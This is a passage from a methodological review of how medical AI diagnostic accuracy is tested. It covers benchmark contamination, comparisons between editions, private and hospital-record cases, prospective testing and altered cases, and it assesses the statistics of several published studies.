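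Because rare diseases are overrepresented in case reports, the team checked whether this affected the scores. Physicians classed 1,181 of the 1,407 cases as rare and 226 as not rare. For 23 of the 26 models, accuracy on the two groups differed by less than 5 points, and the rankings were similar. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the rare diseases. The top model changed from o3 on the rare cases to InternVL-3.5-241B on the others, but with only 226 cases in the second group, that could easily be chance.

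The share of rare diseases may vary from one edition to the next, but this should have little effect on scores. The larger MedGemma model had the widest gap, scoring 5.3 points lower on rare diseases than on the other cases. If the share of rare cases fell from 84% to 70%, its score would rise by only 0.7 points. This comparison does not show how the models would do with ordinary patients, since doctors usually write up a common disease only when something about the patient was unusual.

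### Comparing scores from different editions

Replacing the cases makes it harder to measure progress, because one edition may be harder than another. Suppose an older model scores 35% on one edition and a newer model scores 36% on the next. If the older model would have scored only 31% on the second edition, the newer one is ahead by 5 points, even though the reported scores differ by only 1. Even if two editions of LiveClin's size were equally hard, chance could produce a difference of about 3.5 points between scores near 35%.

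A later edition could also be easier or harder just because a different model wrote the questions. In an experiment on 200 reports, LiveClin counted a question as trivial if three weaker models all answered it correctly. The trivial share was 38.5% for questions written by physicians, 16.5% for those o3 wrote alone, and 5.5% for those o3 revised after criticism.

The most direct remedy is to rerun the older models on each new edition, as LiveClin plans to do. If its $5,000 budget covers the same 26 models, each costs about $190 to run, and the total rises with each added model. Rerunning tests all the models on the same cases, but it does not show why an older model's score changed.

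Another remedy is a private common set of cases, which stays the same while the public editions change. Evaluators can then compare a new model's score with an older model's saved score, even if the older model is no longer available. At LiveClin's rates, having physicians review 140 cases would cost roughly $3,400. But a set of that size has an 8-point margin of error, and reducing it to 2.5 points would take about 1,400 cases, as many as a full edition.

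A common test set also expires, even though its questions are secret, because later models may train on the public case reports behind them. Part of the apparent progress could then be recall of those reports.

### When older models disappear

A model can be rerun only while its developer offers it. Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, a year after its release. That guarantees access for two LiveClin editions, in January and July 2027. OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice before withdrawing a model, according to *OpenAI models*, an unofficial tracker. The tracker already lists GPT-5 as deprecated, meaning due for withdrawal. Another unofficial list, Killed by OpenAI, records that the company's first reasoning models lasted about a year and one preview model only five months.

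In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would soon retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the clearest sign of recall in Lopez and colleagues' results. Once it is retired, nobody can test it again with more patients.

A rerun of the AUDIOLOGYBENCH study could also test different models under the same names, because two of its 11 names are general labels, not fixed versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that safeguards pass many biology questions to Opus models. If a case about a dangerous infection set off these safeguards, the evaluator might record an Opus answer as Fable's. Evaluators therefore need to log which model gave each answer.

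Downloaded copies of open models avoid most of these problems. Half of the 26 models in LiveClin's test are open, including InternVL-3.5-241B, which came within 1.3 points of the top score. An evaluator could run that model on every edition as a fixed baseline, although it needs expensive hardware because of its size.

Researchers can grade saved answers with newer models, even after the tested models are gone, but they cannot find out how the tested models would have handled a new patient. AUDIOLOGYBENCH collected its answers in August 2025 and graded them with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that November.

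### Openness and secrecy

LiveClin's questions and answers are public, so developers can train on them from the day of release, either deliberately or accidentally, when their web-scraping software collects a copy.

Keeping the questions private is not completely safe either, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. Anthropic, for example, keeps what users send to Fable models for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. This does not mean it trains on the questions, but the evaluator has to trust the company not to.

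Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. AUDIOLOGYBENCH published all 804 of its automatic gradings, along with an audit of some of them. Two audiologists regraded 80 of the interpretations and could look at the audiograms, which the automatic grader, Claude Opus 4.5, had not seen. Opus had reported 34 critical errors that the audiologists did not find, and had missed seven that they did. Its estimate of the overall error rate was still close to theirs, at 36% compared with 28% to 34%. Anyone can check these figures against the published data, but nobody outside LiveClin's team can check its private sets, so the oddly uniform scores remain unexplained.

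Some teams compromise by publishing part of a benchmark, as NOHARM did. Another option is to keep each edition private until the next one replaces it, then publish it. On LiveClin's schedule, outsiders would wait six months to check the questions, and any mistakes would affect the rankings in the meantime.

Evaluators generally need NEJM's permission to republish vignettes from its cases, but they can list the case numbers and share their prompts. Other researchers with a subscription can then rebuild the set, though their vignettes may not be identical. LiveClin uses open-access reports, whose licences generally allow republication, sometimes with limits on commercial use or altered versions.

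## Unpublished, altered and prospective cases as alternatives

Sets of post-cutoff cases expire as models with later cutoffs appear. Researchers can instead test models on unpublished cases, such as private vignettes and hospital records, or on patients whose doctors do not yet know the diagnosis. They can also alter published cases so that a remembered answer is wrong.

### Six vignettes kept private

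Besides the NEJM cases, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview six vignettes adapted from a well-known study of early diagnostic programs. Researchers have kept these cases unreleased to prevent models from memorising them.

The model had to name three possible diagnoses, list findings for and against each, choose the most likely one and suggest up to three next steps. Physicians graded every part, so a score of 97% does not mean that 97% of the diagnoses were right.

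o1-preview's median score was 97%, and GPT-4's was 92%. In an earlier study, 50 physicians had attempted the same vignettes. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%.

These scores are some evidence that both models can reason about cases they have not seen, but six cases are too few to compare the models. After adjusting for the difficulty of each case, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that o1-preview scored 4.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4, with a 95% interval from −19.0 to 27.7. Even its 20.2-point lead over physicians with conventional resources was not quite statistically significant. If most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of cases, reducing the margin of error from 23 points to 5 would take about 130 vignettes. A larger set would also need harder cases, since GPT-4's median score was only 8 points below the maximum.

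The high scores also do not show how much recall contributed to o1-preview's results on the NEJM cases, because the private vignettes may be easier and were scored differently.

Tests of commercial models may also have exposed the vignettes to developers. In the earlier study, researchers ran GPT-4 on them three times, and half of the physicians could consult it. If a developer trained a later model on such conversations, the training data would include the vignettes together with GPT-4's answers, which were mostly good. There is no sign that this happened, but evaluators can avoid the risk only by testing models that run on their own computers.

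A bigger private set, such as the unreleased part of NOHARM, gives more precise scores but takes more of physicians' time to build.

### Emergency department records

Hospitals hold far more unpublished cases than any private collection of vignettes. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and then went to a general medical ward or intensive care. They could not retrieve one patient's data, which left 79.

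The team tested o1 and GPT-4o at three points in each patient's care. At triage, a nurse had recorded the main complaint, vital signs and a short note. After the emergency physician's evaluation, the record also included a fuller history, an examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. At admission, it also included notes from the ward or intensive care team.

Two internal medicine physicians worked from the same information, and everyone's list could contain up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians had established each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, and they graded the lists. The table shows how often a list included the exact diagnosis or something very close:

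| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

These percentages come from the preprint. The version published in *Science* in 2026 has 76 patients, so its percentages differ slightly.

In the preprint, o1's lead over the better physician shrinks from nine patients at triage to three at admission. Chance could easily explain a lead of three. A lead of nine is statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 20 patients for whom just one of the two was right.

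The graders did not know who had written each list. To hide differences in style, the team used a language model to spell out abbreviations and put every list in the same format. A physician checked 100 of the converted lists and found one error. The graders also had to say whether each list came from a person or a model, and both answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time. The preprint calls the blinding successful, but if its percentages are shares of all the lists, one grader was right in about 90% of their guesses and the other in about 18%. The first grader may therefore have recognised some lists, though too few to change the results much.

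Memorisation is a very unlikely explanation for o1's scores, because the records were never public. But hospital records can still reveal the answer, because they contain the opinions of the doctors and nurses who treated the patient. The triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission notes included the team's assessment and plan, so a model could score well at admission by repeating what those doctors suspected. The comparison with the two physicians is still fair, since they read the same notes, but the 79.7% does not measure unaided diagnosis.

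The experiment also tests more ordinary medicine than CPCs do. A random sample of admitted patients includes common illnesses, and the notes contained irrelevant details and often lacked important information. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), most studies that compare physicians with AI instead use simulated vignettes and structured case narratives, and their results do not establish safety or effectiveness in patient care.

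The emergency department study does not establish them either. Neither the model nor the comparison physicians could examine patients or ask them questions. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors must often decide who needs admission or immediate treatment, which is a different task from naming the disease.

This kind of study takes a lot of work and is hard to repeat exactly. Each comparison physician had to work through 237 sets of notes, and the graders scored 945 lists. Privacy rules generally prevent a hospital from publishing its records, so another team would have to use its own patients. The final diagnoses are also less certain than those in CPCs, because they rest on two physicians' reading of the record and usually not on a pathologist's findings.

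### CaBot and undiagnosed patients

A model cannot have memorised a diagnosis that the patient's doctors have not found. Buckley and colleagues used referral letters for undiagnosed patients to test CaBot, a system they designed to imitate the experts who discuss CPCs.

CaBot runs on a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in this test and o3 in the team's other experiments. It retrieves two similar CPCs and uses the experts' discussions as examples of style. It can then search a library of 1.6 million medical abstracts up to 25 times before writing a differential diagnosis with citations. When testing CaBot on NEJM cases, the team excluded the abstract of the case being diagnosed from the library.

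The letters came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for patients whose illness remains unexplained after extensive testing. Buckley and colleagues obtained 84 letters and could use 72. A genetic counsellor compared CaBot's answers with the network's conclusions:

| Result | All 72 patients | 26 diagnosed through the network's evaluation | 46 with only a suggested diagnosis |
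|---|---|---|---|
| Correct broad category of disease | 50 (69%) | 16 (62%) | 34 (74%) |
| Specific disease or gene named | 46 (64%) | 13 (50%) | 33 (72%) |

The abstract reports that CaBot identified the "working diagnosis" in 50 of the 72 cases, but that figure counts any answer in the right broad category as correct. For 46 of the patients, the reference answer was only a hypothesis that the network had formed from their medical records. CaBot matched these hypotheses more often than the diagnoses made through evaluation. A match with a hypothesis shows that CaBot's answer was similar to that of the network's experts, but both could be wrong.

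Some of the letters also mentioned the diagnosis, presumably as one that doctors had considered. On 26 letters that did not mention it, CaBot got the broad category right in 10 cases (38%) and named the specific disease or gene in eight. If those 26 are among the 72, it got the category right in 40 of the other 46 (87%). Part of the difference may be because diseases that no doctor has thought of are harder to identify. Still, the 38% is a better guide to how often CaBot can suggest something new, although its 95% interval is wide, from about 22% to 57%.

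Recall is less likely here than with published cases, but still possible. The network had reached its conclusions before Buckley and colleagues ran the test, and doctors often publish reports on patients with newly explained rare diseases. Such a report could be in GPT-5.4's training data or CaBot's library.

CaBot also produced the first AI diagnosis that NEJM has printed in a CPC. Because the diagnosis appeared in the article, CaBot must have produced it before publication and could not have learned the answer from the article. However, Buckley and colleagues do not say whether CaBot gave its diagnosis before the patient's doctors knew the answer, or whether it had only one attempt. The printed diagnosis is therefore not evidence of how CaBot would perform in a prospective test.

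In a separate test, five physicians read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the original NEJM expert, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials and generally rated CaBot's discussions higher. The team used recent cases to reduce the risk of memorisation, but this test measured the quality of the writing and argument more than diagnostic accuracy.

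The same project produced CPC-Bench, a set of ten tasks based on NEJM cases. Besides diagnosis, the tasks include planning diagnostic tests, finding the source of a medical claim and interpreting images. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) recommend assessing a system's reasoning, safety and use of resources as well as its final answer, and CPC-Bench partly does this. The questions for the CPC-Bench leaderboard are private, but they are based on published cases that models may have trained on.

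### Testing before the answer is known

In a prospective test, the model gives its diagnosis before anyone knows the answer, so the answer cannot be in its training data or turn up in a web search. The evaluator saves the response with its date and the exact model version, then waits for the biopsy, genetic test or other result that settles the question.

The main drawback of prospective cases is the delay. A genetic diagnosis may take months, by which point the developer may have replaced the model. Some patients never get a firm diagnosis, and leaving them out favours diseases that are easy to confirm. For example, if a model is right about 80% of patients who get a diagnosis within a year and 40% of those who do not, a study that counts only the first group will find an accuracy of 80%.

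Nori and colleagues came close to a prospective test with Case 18-2025, which describes a 63-year-old woman who became breathless on exertion. They ran MAI-DxO on the case on 26 June 2025, the day NEJM published it. The models behind MAI-DxO could not have trained on the article, whatever their stated cutoffs. But the diagnosis was already public, so a system with web access could have looked it up. A single case also provides almost no evidence about accuracy.

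Evaluators could run several models on every Case Record on its publication day and save the answers. This would cost very little and produce about 36 cases a year. Each saved answer would remain free of contamination from the published article, even after newer models had trained on the case. But evaluators could use the answers to compare only models that were available when the cases were published, because newer models could not answer those cases under the same conditions.

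### Altered cases

Some researchers alter published cases because these are much easier to obtain than hospital records. They may change details so that a different diagnosis is correct, or remove the evidence that settles the diagnosis. In a multiple-choice test, they can replace the correct option with "none of the above".

An evaluator could alter the SDBench case of the patient who drank hand sanitizer so that the patient drank antifreeze instead, and change the blood and urine results to match. A model that still diagnosed hand sanitizer poisoning would probably be recalling the original case. That mistake is stronger evidence of recall than a lower score, because a model can get an altered case wrong for many reasons.

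CPC-Bench includes a mild version of this test, which removes normal findings that a doctor would have had to look for, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. On average, the share of cases in which models ranked the correct diagnosis first fell by 2% to 3%. This small drop could mean that the models remembered the answers and hardly needed the missing findings, or that the abnormal findings were usually enough for a diagnosis.

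Another CPC-Bench task reveals the case in stages. After the first stage, o3's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 27% of 377 cases and GPT-4o's in 24%. By the fifth, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points for o3 and 15 for GPT-4o. If the models had recognised most of the cases from the opening lines, their accuracy should have been high from the first stage. The gradual improvement suggests that they used the evidence, although more text also gives a model more chances to recognise a case.

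Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, changed the MedQA exam questions much more aggressively. They first changed only the instructions, telling models that more than one option could be correct instead of only one. The median accuracy of 16 models fell from 86% to 80%. Four leading models still scored above 90%, while Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 lost more than 35%.

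They then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and had another AI system try to make that model fail. The attacking system had six methods, including adding wrong options, a distracting story or a physiologically impossible detail. It could read the model's replies and try again for up to five rounds. On average, the models ended up answering 94% of the questions incorrectly. Even the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%.

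Pan and colleagues suggest that high scores on the original questions may reflect superficial memorisation. The 94% is weak evidence for that, partly because a single failure in five rounds was enough to count. If each round had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who succeeded 43% of the time would reach 94% after five rounds. For o4-mini, 21% per round would be enough to produce its overall rate. A physician facing an opponent trained to exploit hesitation might also change some correct answers.

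The team's results on HealthBench, a set of open-ended health questions, also point to fragility more than memorisation. The best model, o3, scored only 42% on the 192 questions used, so the models had clearly not memorised ideal answers. Yet when the attacker targeted things the six best models had got right, those models failed more than 70% of the time.

To separate memorisation from fragility, an evaluator could make the same kinds of changes to cases the model may have seen and to cases it cannot have seen. Suppose a model's accuracy changes as follows:

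| Cases | Original version | Altered version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly seen in training | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Not seen in training | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

Altering the cases lowered the model's score by 5 points on unseen cases and by 21 points on cases it may have seen in training. Sensitivity to the changes can therefore explain about 5 of the 21 points, and recall of the original answers could plausibly explain the other 16. If the score had fallen by 21 points in both groups, there would have been no sign of memorisation. This design still requires some post-cutoff or private cases, and the changes must be similarly difficult in both groups.

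The altered cases must also make medical sense. Changing the diagnosis may require changing the symptoms, test results and responses to treatment, and one overlooked detail could make the case impossible to solve. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of robustness tests, warns that they can diverge from clinical reality, for example because their data can be more complete or more neatly structured than routine records. Physicians can check the changes, but the cost of their time offsets much of the money saved by using published cases.

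### The methods compared

The table compares these methods with testing on post-cutoff case reports. The numbers of cases are those in the studies described, not upper limits.

| Method | Memorisation risk | Number of cases | Realism | Cost | Replicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff case reports | Low at first, but rises as newer models train on the reports | About 20 to 65 from NEJM, or hundreds from open-access journals | Edited accounts of unusual patients | Low for small sets, higher if physicians review every case | Good while the tested model remains available |
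| Unreleased vignettes | Low unless the text leaks | 6 | Edited accounts | Moderate, since physicians must write and grade them | Poor, because outsiders cannot see the cases |
| Hospital records | Very low | 79 in the preprint, 76 in the published version | High, with ordinary patients and incomplete notes | High, because of record review and privacy safeguards | Other hospitals can repeat the method, but not with the same patients |
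| Letters about undiagnosed patients | Low, but higher if someone later publishes the diagnosis | 72, of which 26 had a diagnosis from the network's evaluation | Real patients, but with very rare diseases | High, because experts must investigate each patient | Poor, because the letters are private |
| Prospective cases | None if the model answers before the diagnosis exists | Few at first, growing over time | High if the patients come from routine care | High, mainly because of the wait | Others can check saved answers but cannot repeat the test under the same conditions |
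| Altered published cases | Reduced, though the model may recognise the original | 100 questions per model from MedQA | Varies, and poor if the changes are implausible | Low if automated, higher with physician checks | Good if researchers publish the altered versions |
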